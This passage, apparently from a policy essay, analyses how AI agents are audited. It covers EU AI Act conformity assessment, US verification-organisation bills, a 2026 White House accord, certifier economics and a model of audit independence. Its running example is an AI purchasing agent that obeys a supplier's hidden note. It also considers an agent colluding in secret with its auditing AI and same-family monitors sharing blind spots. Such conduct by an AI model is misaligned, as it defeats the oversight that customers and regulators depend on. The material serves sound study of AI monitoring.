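The other group comes from Annex III of the Act, which lists uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. For every heading except biometrics, Article 43 prescribes internal control, which involves no outside body. A provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, or common specifications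 that the Commission has adopted. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an assessment organisation designated by a national authority.

Under internal control, the provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its own technical documentation to see whether the AI system complies, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and keeps the papers for ten years. The CE mark on software for screening job applicants therefore represents the provider's own conclusion that the software complies. The signature has some weight because an authority can later demand the documents and penalise a provider whose declaration was false.

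A notified body reviews the same management system and documentation, but it can also ask for more evidence, run its own tests and refuse a certificate. The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, but the state decides which bodies qualify. When police, immigration or asylum authorities want to use a biometric system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place, so the assessor can't be chosen.

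According to the preamble to the Act, lawmakers limited outside assessment of other systems "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had most of their experience in product safety. Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven headings later, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. EU lawmakers therefore accepted self-assessment partly as a temporary measure.

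Nobody can yet say how well it works, because the duties have not started. Providers of systems on the Annex III list must comply from 2 December 2027, and providers of AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the EU's Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them in 2026.

Article 43 would probably not apply to the purchasing agent, since matching invoices to orders is not on the list of high-risk uses. If the same company sold an agent that ranked job applicants, that agent would be high-risk, and the company could assess it through internal control.

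### The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those that carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model, including by adversarial testing, but does not require the developer to use external evaluators.

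The code of practice that accompanies these rules goes further, because companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models in addition to running their own tests. A company may skip the external evaluation if it can show that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the full process. It may also go ahead without evaluators if it looked for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not find suitable ones, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

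The first exception depends on a comparison the company itself makes, though it has to justify the comparison to the EU's AI Office. The second is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it also gives a company a reason not to search hard for them.

The code also has limited legal force. Schwab and colleagues explain that a developer may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but that only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The code binds only its signatories, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

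### Independent verification organisations in the United States

American lawmakers have taken up a newer legal category, the independent verification organisation (IVO). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an IVO as a licensed, expert-led body that impartially assesses whether an AI system meets specific criteria for safety, risk and trustworthiness. The licence separates an IVO from an ordinary audit firm, because a public authority decides who qualifies and can withdraw the status.

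The table lists the main measures, drawn from Kalkar and colleagues' survey of the legislation and, for the Great American AI Act, from the draft text.

| Measure | Who is assessed | By whom | How often | Who approves the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted July 2026) | Large frontier developers, by obligation | Auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies | Yearly from 2028 | No authority named |
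| California SB 813 (enacted September 2026) | Nobody has to be | Designated IVOs | No schedule, because assessment is voluntary | California's Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 (enacted September 2026) | Nobody; the duty falls on AI auditors, who must register by 2029 | Registered auditors | No schedule | The same agency keeps the register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted May 2026) | Companies that volunteer an AI system | Up to five IVOs, in a pilot | No schedule, because assessment is voluntary | Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection |
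| FRONTIER AI Act (introduced in Congress, July 2026) | Very large frontier developers, by obligation | Licensed IVOs | Every six months | US Department of Commerce |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft, June 2026) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, by obligation | Licensed IVOs | Within a year of enactment, then every six months | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce |

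None of the enacted laws both requires an assessment and provides for official approval of the assessor. Illinois requires an audit but leaves others to judge which auditors are competent. California approves assessors but doesn't require developers to use them. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported in June that the sponsors of the two California bills were amending them to work together, so a later law could require developers to use an assessor from a list that already exists. The two federal proposals would both require assessment and provide for approval of assessors, but Congress has passed neither.

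What Illinois requires of auditors will depend largely on how "financially independent" is interpreted. A strict reading would bar an auditor from depending on fees from the developer it audits. That would rule out the usual model, in which the developer pays, and someone else would have to fund the audit. Under a looser reading, the auditor would only have to own no shares in the developer and do no other work for it.

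Connecticut's pilot is small, but it comes closest to treating an assessment as proof in the legal sense. A company whose system passes can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. If the purchasing agent paid a false invoice and the customer sued, the software company could point to its verification. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also creates a danger described in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. The harm would be greatest if an IVO had tested the agent on easy cases and a court then took its report as a sign of due care.

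Requiring audits by law does not guarantee that they will be useful either. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology reports that the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

The Illinois law and both federal proposals also deal only with catastrophic risk from frontier models. The Great American AI Act defines this as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as assistance with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. If an AI purchasing agent paid a few million dollars in false invoices, the loss would be well below this threshold. Kalkar and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI, object that such audits address developers' questions and neglect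 the businesses that deploy AI. They want each finding to apply to a defined service in a defined setting, and to lapse when a new version of the model is released. Of the measures in the table, Connecticut's fits this idea best, because its IVOs assess systems and the state sets the standards for risk.

### How the Great American AI Act would control assessors

The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, has unusually detailed rules for assessors. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding sources and submit a plan of its methods. CAISI's director must revoke the licence if the organisation loses its independence, its methods become obsolete, or models it verified turn out not to control catastrophic risk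 well enough.

Under the draft, the developer would have to give the assessor timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose narrow security restrictions, but the assessor would have to report any that materially limited the work. If the assessor decided that new information or a change to a model had invalidated an earlier finding, it would have to tell CAISI within seven days. A developer that refused access or skipped an audit could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

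The draft leaves some weaknesses in place. The developer "shall retain" the assessor, which suggests that the developer would still choose and pay them. Under the draft, risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so an assessor would have to judge economic and social benefits as well as safety. The reports would go to CAISI, and the public could not obtain them through freedom of information requests.

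The US House of Representatives draft also shields licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection may be justified, because a small audit firm could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work. But a careless assessor would risk only its licence and reputation. The draft treats a failed model as grounds for revoking the licence, so assessors still have a fairly strong incentive to be careful, provided that CAISI is willing to revoke a licence when there may be very few qualified organisations.

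### The White House accord of September 2026

The US government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits.

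The company first monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company must also make sure that its models do not break into other systems. An internal team then checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Finally, an independent board committee receives both reviewers' reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

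The accord therefore treats self-assessment, internal review and external audit as complements. This is better than relying on any one of them, at least on paper, because the internal team can usually see more than outsiders can, and the external auditor does not work for the managers whose product is under review. Both reviewers can also report to the board committee, which sits above those managers.

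No law backs the accord. According to Mascellino, Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) likewise summed up its terms for the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

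The original text had no deadlines, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force agreed some with the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

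The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards. An auditor who starts in December may have little to check against, or may help write the standards it will later apply. The task has also become vaguer. The accord called for an assessment of whether the controls work, whereas the December statement, as quoted by Reuters, describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety".

### Criticism of the accord and the case for starting voluntarily

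The main criticism is that the accord defines neither an auditor nor independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. One might give its auditor wide access and broad discretion, while the other might hire a firm that helped design the controls, agree a narrow scope and publish the favourable result. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would gain from rules that required accredited assessors.

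But her argument does not depend on her position. The National Law Review makes the same criticism and adds that the accord sets no test methods, no reporting requirements and no duty to publish results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the government appoints no common auditor. A company could receive a damning report, keep it private and still comply with the accord, as long as its board committee saw the report and made sure the problems were dealt with. The public would have only the company's word that they had been.

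The best argument for starting with voluntary commitments is speed. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and the federal bills may never pass, while the six signatories have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026. Some already give outside evaluators access to their laboratories. If the companies keep their promises, lawmakers can see which kinds of access and reporting were useful before making any compulsory. The accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a starting point for industry-wide standards.

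The National Law Review adds that developers know things about their models that regulators do not, and that detailed technical rules could soon be obsolete. A duty to have working controls and independent tests would probably last longer. The state of the science partly supports this. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, so a law that specified the tests today might require bad ones.

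That is a good reason to leave the test methods open for now, but a much weaker reason to leave independence undefined, because accountants and certifiers have had conflict-of-interest rules for decades. The signatories could adopt such rules before they hire anyone. For example, they could bar an auditor from assessing controls it helped design, and publish what the auditor was not allowed to see.

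## What theoretical models say about independence

When the auditee pays for the assessment, an assessor who finds serious faults in the purchasing agent may lose a client. Economic models of certificate markets help explain when a paid assessor will still be honest and how much it will tell buyers.

### When a paid certifier stays honest

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a certifier that can either inspect products honestly or sell false certificates. In each period, a producer offers one product, whose quality is a random number between 0 and 1. Buyers would pay a price equal to the quality if they knew it. The producer knows the quality in advance, but buyers discover it only after using the product. Without a certifier, buyers pay the average quality, 1/2, for every product.

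Suppose an honest certifier now offers its services for a fee *p* of 0.25. Producers with quality above 0.5 buy a certificate. The remaining products sell for their average quality, 0.25. If inspections cost nothing, the certifier earns 0.125 per period on average, because half of all producers pay the fee.

A producer with a worthless product could get 0.25 for it without a certificate, or 1 with a false top rating, so it would pay a bribe of up to 0.75. If the certifier accepts, buyers find out and never trust it again. The certifier therefore stays honest only if the bribe is worth no more to it than the future profits it would lose:

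λ(1 − *p*) ≤ (δ / (1 − δ)) × (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*)

Here λ is the value to the certifier of each dollar of bribe, *c* is the cost of an inspection, and δ is the value it puts on a dollar next period compared with a dollar today. With λ = 1 and *c* = 0, the condition in the example becomes 0.75 ≤ (δ / (1 − δ)) × 0.125, which holds only if δ is at least 6/7, or about 0.86. A certifier that expected to leave the business soon would have a lower δ and would take the bribe.

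The bribe can be extra business rather than cash. Strausz mentions the allegation that the accounting firm Andersen received lucrative extra contracts in return for approving Enron's accounts. An auditor of AI agents might similarly hope for repeat business or consulting work.

Cheap audits look risky in this model because an auditor with thin profits has little to lose. Competition can also reduce what each auditor has to lose by dividing the work. If two certifiers in the example split the market equally at the same fee, each would have half as much future profit at stake, and δ would have to be at least 12/13, or about 0.92.

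The model also bears on the choice between self-assessment and external audit. A producer that sells repeatedly could assess its own products publicly and rely on its reputation. If one producer sells in every period, this works when δ is at least 0.67. A certifier needs a δ of at least 0.85, even at the best possible fee, so honesty is easier to sustain with self-assessment. But if three producers take turns, each waits three periods for its next sale and has less reason to protect its reputation. Self-assessment then needs a δ of at least 0.87, which gives the certifier a small advantage because it works for all three. By this logic, a company that sells its purchasing agent to a steady stream of customers has a much stronger reason to be honest about it than a start-up hoping for one large contract.

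Both kinds of reputation depend on buyers discovering the truth, which they always do in Strausz's model. In practice, a customer may never notice that the purchasing agent obeyed a hidden note. If buyers detected only one false certificate in ten, the profits at stake would have to be about ten times as large to deter the same bribe. Reputation is therefore least effective at deterring false certificates when failures are rare and hidden, and customers most need an assessor to find those failures.

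Strausz also questions the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which separated auditing from consulting after the Enron scandal. He argues that auditors have less reason to stay honest when they have less future income to lose. This is less convincing where a client can cancel the consulting contract after an unfavorable audit, because the auditor then has a reason to be lenient.

### What certifiers choose to reveal

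An honest certifier may still tell buyers very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, finds that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and can still keep a large share of the gains from trade. For example, if customers treated every uncertified purchasing agent as the worst on the market, any vendor with a better agent would pay for a certificate, even one that contained little information.

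Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, trace his monopoly result partly to the assumption that every certificate costs the same. If a certifier can charge different prices for different certificates, it earns the most by revealing everything. Such pricing would be dangerous in AI audits, because an auditor who earned more for a better grade would have a reason to award it. Stahl and Strausz avoid this problem by assuming the certifier is truthful.

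According to *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, a paper in the *American Economic Review*, pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and a social planner could improve the outcome by raising the pass mark.

*Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) shows that less precise certificates can reduce the temptation to bribe. Suppose customers would pay $100,000 for an agent that resists hidden notes and nothing for one that does not. With exact certificates, the vendor of a bad agent would pay up to $100,000 for a false certificate. If the certifier sometimes gives good agents the lower of two grades, customers might pay $40,000 for an agent with that grade. A bad agent would get the lower grade without a bribe, so its vendor would gain only $60,000 from a false top grade.

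This argument applies only to bare grades. It is no reason to withhold a detailed audit report, whose test results other people can check.

### Credit ratings and shopping for a good result

Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one agency would go to another that would give it one. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) model this behaviour, together with the agencies' own wish to attract business, in *The Credit Ratings Game*. They find that agencies inflate ratings more when many investors take them at face value, and when an agency would lose less by getting caught. They expect both conditions in booms. Companies buying their first AI agents may also take safety assessments at face value.

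A company that shops around for audits can mislead customers even if every auditor is honest. Suppose an honest audit has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault in the purchasing agent. If the company commissions three independent audits and publishes only the best, its chance of having a clean report to publish rises to about 49% (1 − 0.8³).

Bolton and colleagues find that two competing agencies serve investors worse than one because issuers can shop for ratings. This seems to contradict Lizzeri's finding that competition can improve disclosure, but the harm comes from the issuer's freedom to hide bad ratings. Bolton and colleagues propose making issuers pay before they learn the rating and requiring publication of every rating an agency produces. An equivalent rule for AI agents would require the company to register each audit before it starts and publish the result. The company would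 still choose the auditor, but it would gain much less from trying several.

### Other ways of paying the assessor

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company. Insurers could pay, a regulator could run a funding pool, an industry body could collect a levy from developers, or business customers in high-stakes sectors could contribute. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because both have more reason to want an accurate result. For insurers, this argument depends on how much of the losses they bear, which is the difficulty with AIUC's incentives.

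Kalkar and colleagues give the most detailed plan for a pooled fund. The law would require AI companies to pay into it, and a separate administrator would choose the assessor. A company could object to an assessor that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but it could not pick the replacement. The administrator would pay the assessor for completing agreed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

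*Both eyes open*, a 2023 model of private AI regulators, compares a bounty for each unsafe company a regulator catches with a "vigilant" payment, which every regulator receives but loses if the government discovers wrongdoing that the regulator should have caught. Bounties are attractive while unsafe behaviour is common, but a regulator good enough to deter it would have nobody left to catch and would go out of business. The vigilant payment avoids that problem, provided that the government can find some of the wrongdoing itself.

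Stahl and Strausz argue that buyers can be less well informed when they pay for certification than when sellers do. If sellers pay, good sellers buy certificates, so buyers can infer something from the lack of one. Buyers pay for certification only when they are unsure about quality, so a certifier that wants their business profits from keeping them unsure. The model leaves out bribery, however, which is the main worry about payment by sellers. Stahl and Strausz also find that payment by buyers can be better for society if someone subsidises the certifier so that it charges less than its costs.

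Whoever pays for an audit, a vendor that supplies the test sample can manipulate it. Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer-testing organisation, used to order products directly from manufacturers, but it found that they were manipulating the samples and now buys from shops. An auditor could likewise test an AI purchasing agent through an ordinary customer account instead of using a version the vendor has prepared.

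These arguments make a good case for separating payment from control, but they do not show which arrangement would work best for AI. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on the alternatives and declined to recommend one. However, a field trial in another industry has tested a change in how auditors are paid.

### The case for insiders

Changing who pays an outside assessor does not give the assessor insiders' knowledge. According to economic research cited by Kalkar and colleagues, people who run a risky activity usually know more about its risks than outsiders do, but may put too little effort into understanding or reducing them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that outside evaluators of frontier models rarely had more than a few weeks to work, and often only days.

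Outside assessors who depend on a company's goodwill for access to its next model have a reason to be tactful, even if somebody else pays them. Publicity can make this worse. Brundage and colleagues warn that hostile press coverage of safety incidents could lead developers to hide information and assessors to soften their conclusions. An engineer may be more willing to tell an internal auditor about a serious fault if neither expects the press to report it.

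An internal team may find enough additional faults to outweigh its conflict of interest. Suppose it would find 60% of the serious faults in the purchasing agent and report half of those to the board, while an outside firm would find 30% and report 90% of them. The internal team would then report 30% of all the serious faults, and the outside firm 27%. But the customer may not learn of any of the faults the internal team reports, so the outside review could be more useful for deciding whether to buy the agent, even if the internal review is more useful for fixing it.

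### Grading an audit on three scales

Ghanem and Al-Bander also multiply the chance of catching a fault by the chance of reporting it, and add a condition about evidence. They grade each of their three parts of independence from 0 to 3 and use the lowest grade as the overall grade.

| Grade | Who controls the assessor | What the agent and the auditing AI share | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed |
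|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | A second team under the same management | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The agent's operators or its technical provider |
| 2 | A separate firm that the assessed organisation hires and pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, if it invents a record before depositing it with a witness |
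| 3 | An assessor that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI components, and the auditor has its own source of data | Nobody, unless they can break the secure hardware that vouches for the records |

If the vendor will not disclose which model the agent runs on, the audit can score no higher than 1 for sharing. This default is sensible because an auditor cannot rule out a shared weakness in a model it cannot identify.

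### The chance that two reviewers miss the same fault

Suppose the purchasing agent misses a fault with probability *a*, and the auditing AI misses it with probability *b*. The correlation between their misses, *r*, runs from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss is:

*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the probability that both miss a given fault is 0.01 + 0.09*r*. They would both miss 1% of faults if their misses were independent and 10% if they were perfectly correlated, in which case the second reviewer catches no faults that the first misses.

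A related formula gives the number of independent reviewers that a panel of *n* is worth, if every pair has correlation *r*:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

At a correlation of 0.5, five reviewers are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of reviewers would be worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was worth about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44.

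The best-known figure from these models is for an internal audit team that reads ordinary logs from the provider and checks a purchasing agent with a second AI agent from the same model family. Each agent misses 10% of faults, and 90% of those misses have a shared cause, such as a hidden instruction that fools both. Out of 1,000 faults, the purchasing agent misses 100. The auditing agent misses 90 of these for the shared reason and catches nearly all of the other ten, or about 9.9% of the purchasing agent's misses. The team reports what it catches with probability 0.6, so 0.099 × 0.6 = 5.9% of the missed faults are reported.

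### Five ways to audit the purchasing agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the model to four kinds of fault: a supplier's hidden note stops the agent from flagging a mismatch, the agent accepts a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, an operator rewrites the log afterwards, and the agent and the auditing AI secretly coordinate. In the model, an auditor can detect the hidden note or the duplicate invoice only if there is a log the agent cannot edit. Detecting the other two faults requires records that reveal any later change.

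The percentages below are the share of faults, among those the purchasing agent missed, that the audit would catch and report. The worst case is the kind of fault the audit handles least well.

| Arrangement | Grades for control, sharing and evidence | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attests to its own conduct | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Internal audit with the same model family and ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 3.0% | 0% |
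| External firm with the agent's model family and tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Internal team with different tools and attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| External firm with different tools and attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 83.7% | 77.3% |

"Attested" means secure hardware certifies the records. Internal audit averages 3.0% rather than 5.9% because it scores zero on the two faults it cannot detect from its logs.

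Moving from internal audit to an external firm that uses the agent's model family raises the average detection rate from 3.0% to 29.2%, mostly because the external firm has better records. It catches and reports 90% of rewritten logs but only 8.9% of each other type of fault. According to the formulas, its average would be about 4.5% if it had to use the same ordinary logs as the internal team.

The internal team with different tools does much better than the external firm that shares the agent's model, so a company with a limited budget might gain more from changing its auditors' tools than from hiring outsiders. The gap between the last two rows comes entirely from Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumption that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches and a hired firm reports 90%. If both reported 90%, both would average 83.7%. The model therefore provides no evidence that outsiders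 are more honest, and the economics of certification gives reasons to doubt that a hired firm would always report 90%.

### Which results survive other assumptions

Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the miss rates, the reporting rates and most of the correlations, so none of these percentages is a measured detection rate. They warn readers not to treat the results as predictions. The 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% if the share of common misses varies from 80% to 95% and the internal team's reporting rate varies from 0.4 to 0.8.

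The assumption of 90% shared misses looks plausible for two agents on the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports an experiment in which two such agents failed together on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. If both agents failed equally often, the correlation between their failures was about 0.92, close to the 0.89 in the internal-audit example. But these were failures at tasks, and agents may miss faults in an audit for other reasons.

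The figures for different tools are more doubtful. Ghanem and Al-Bander's top grade combines models from several vendors with a plain program that matches invoices. They assume that only 5% of misses at this grade have a shared cause, a value they borrow from IEC 61508's range for diverse electronics. The program should catch the duplicate invoice, but it cannot detect a hidden note or secret coordination. The auditor relies on the other models for those faults, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that vendor and model-family labels are weak signs of independence. An earlier paper by Ghanem, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

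Ghanem and Al-Bander tested a less favourable assumption, in which models from different vendors share 46% of their misses on those faults. The worst case then falls from 77.3% to 45.8% for the external firm, and from 51.6% to 30.6% for the internal team with different tools. The internal team still does better than the external firm that shares the agent's model. By the same formulas, its average would be higher as long as it reported more than about 39% of the faults it caught. The advantage of different tools is therefore one of the more robust results, though it could disappear in a company that conceals most of the faults its reviewers find.

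The zeros in the table follow from the rule that an auditor cannot detect certain faults without suitable records, so they do not depend on the assumed correlations. But this rule is too strict for many real audits. An auditor who suspected that someone had rewritten the purchasing agent's log could compare it with bank statements or call the supplier.

The model also leaves out everything human auditors do except decide whether to report what the auditing AI has caught. An internal team that read invoices and designed its own attacks could do far better than 5.9%. Because the model doesn't count false alarms, an auditor that flagged every invoice would score very well.

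The model's result for large panels is also disputed. In the model, if a shared cause makes all reviewers miss the same 9% of faults, adding reviewers cannot reduce the share that escapes below 9%. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the study, pointed out that correlation between pairs of reviewers does not prove that such a limit exists. Some faults may just be harder to catch than others, so each extra reviewer would still have a chance of catching them.

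Ghanem and Al-Bander accepted the objection and compared the two explanations, using a miss rate of 10% and the correlation from the panel of AI judges. If there is a shared cause, 4.6% of faults get past all the reviewers on a panel of nine. If the faults vary in difficulty, only 0.9% do. Both explanations give the same result for two reviewers, so researchers would need to test panels of at least three to tell them apart. Until they do, companies have good reason to prefer one different reviewer to several similar ones, but no good reason to assume that extra reviewers are useless.

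### Whether the lowest grade should decide

Ghanem and Al-Bander defend the lowest-grade rule by arguing that someone who wants an undeserved favourable audit needs to exploit only one weakness. A captured auditor can sign off on anything, an auditor with the agent's blind spots will miss what the agent misses, and altered records can support any conclusion.

The argument works only if the same number means roughly the same protection on each scale, and often it does not. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a provisional minimum of 2 on every scale for high-risk agents. The internal team with different tools and attested records falls below that minimum because it scores 1 for control. Yet its worst case is better than that of an audit scoring exactly 2, 2, 2 (51.6% compared with 45.8%), and their averages are almost equal (55.8% and 56.9%).

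Audits with the same overall grade can also differ greatly. If a regulator appointed the auditor but the auditor had to rely on the provider's ordinary logs, the audit would score 3, 3 and 1. Its overall grade would be 1, the same as the internal team's, but its worst case would be zero.

Ghanem and Al-Bander compared the rule of using the lowest of an audit's three grades with alternatives across all 64 possible combinations of grades. Averaging the grades gave an audit more credit than its worst case deserved in 92% of combinations, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. Multiplying the grades overstated the worst case in 16% of combinations but understated it in 34%, compared with 23% for the lowest grade. This is strong evidence against averaging, at least within the model, but it does not show that using the lowest grade is the best rule.

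Their protocol also requires the auditor to publish all three grades, which are more useful to a customer than the overall grade because they suggest what to ask. A customer can ask whether the internal team reports to the board if the grades are 1, 3, 3, or who was able to edit the logs if they are 3, 3, 1.

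## What controlled experiments have found

The theoretical models rely on an assumption about how often a paid auditor hides a fault. A field trial in Gujarat, India, measured something close to this rate among auditors of factory pollution.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. Among other safeguards, an audit firm can work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off a firm that files false reports.

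Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, for a two-year reform. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the fund also paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

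The reform fixed the audit fee at 45,000 rupees. Plants outside the reform paid about 24,000 on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors under the old rules were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants outside the reform. The auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied.

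The reform cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come just from attracting better auditors. The improvement was incomplete, since more readings still fell just below the particle limit than the engineers' measurements could explain.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reform than at the others. This result is less secure than the one on reporting, because the difference shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped, and the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely threatened to close plants that were slightly over a limit, but when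 pollution was over ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in more than 70% of cases. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mostly where plants expected a serious penalty. An honest report on an AI agent might likewise change little if nobody has to act on it.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package and had too few plants to test each part separately. The parts also depend on one another. If nobody repeated the readings, auditors could take a higher fee without doing more accurate work, and repeating the readings would help less if plants could still choose lenient auditors. There is some weaker evidence that pay for accuracy helped by itself, because the pollution auditors reported jumped when this pay began. But that comparison was not randomised, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.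 The trial is therefore good evidence for the whole package, but much weaker evidence for paying AI auditors from a pooled fund without re-checking their work.

Re-checking an AI agent would also be harder than re-measuring a chimney, which a second engineer can do with the same equipment. A second assessor could rerun 20% of the hidden-note tests on the purchasing agent, but would need the same model version and permissions, and a small difference in results might be ordinary variation between runs. Random assignment would not stop a developer from restricting the assessment either. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

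Both groups of plants had external auditors, so the trial did not test whether outsiders do better than internal teams. It does show that an external auditor can be very unreliable when the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor.

### Bias in assessors who try to be accurate

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their readings were false. In three experiments, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, 2010) found that a conflict of interest can also mislead assessors who are trying to be honest.

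The first experiment involved 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and the others read that they worked for an outside investor. Auditors in the company group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% in the investor group.

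The gap is modest and barely statistically significant (p = 0.037). But it came from a few words on a questionnaire, with no real client or fee, even though the participants had reason to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal.

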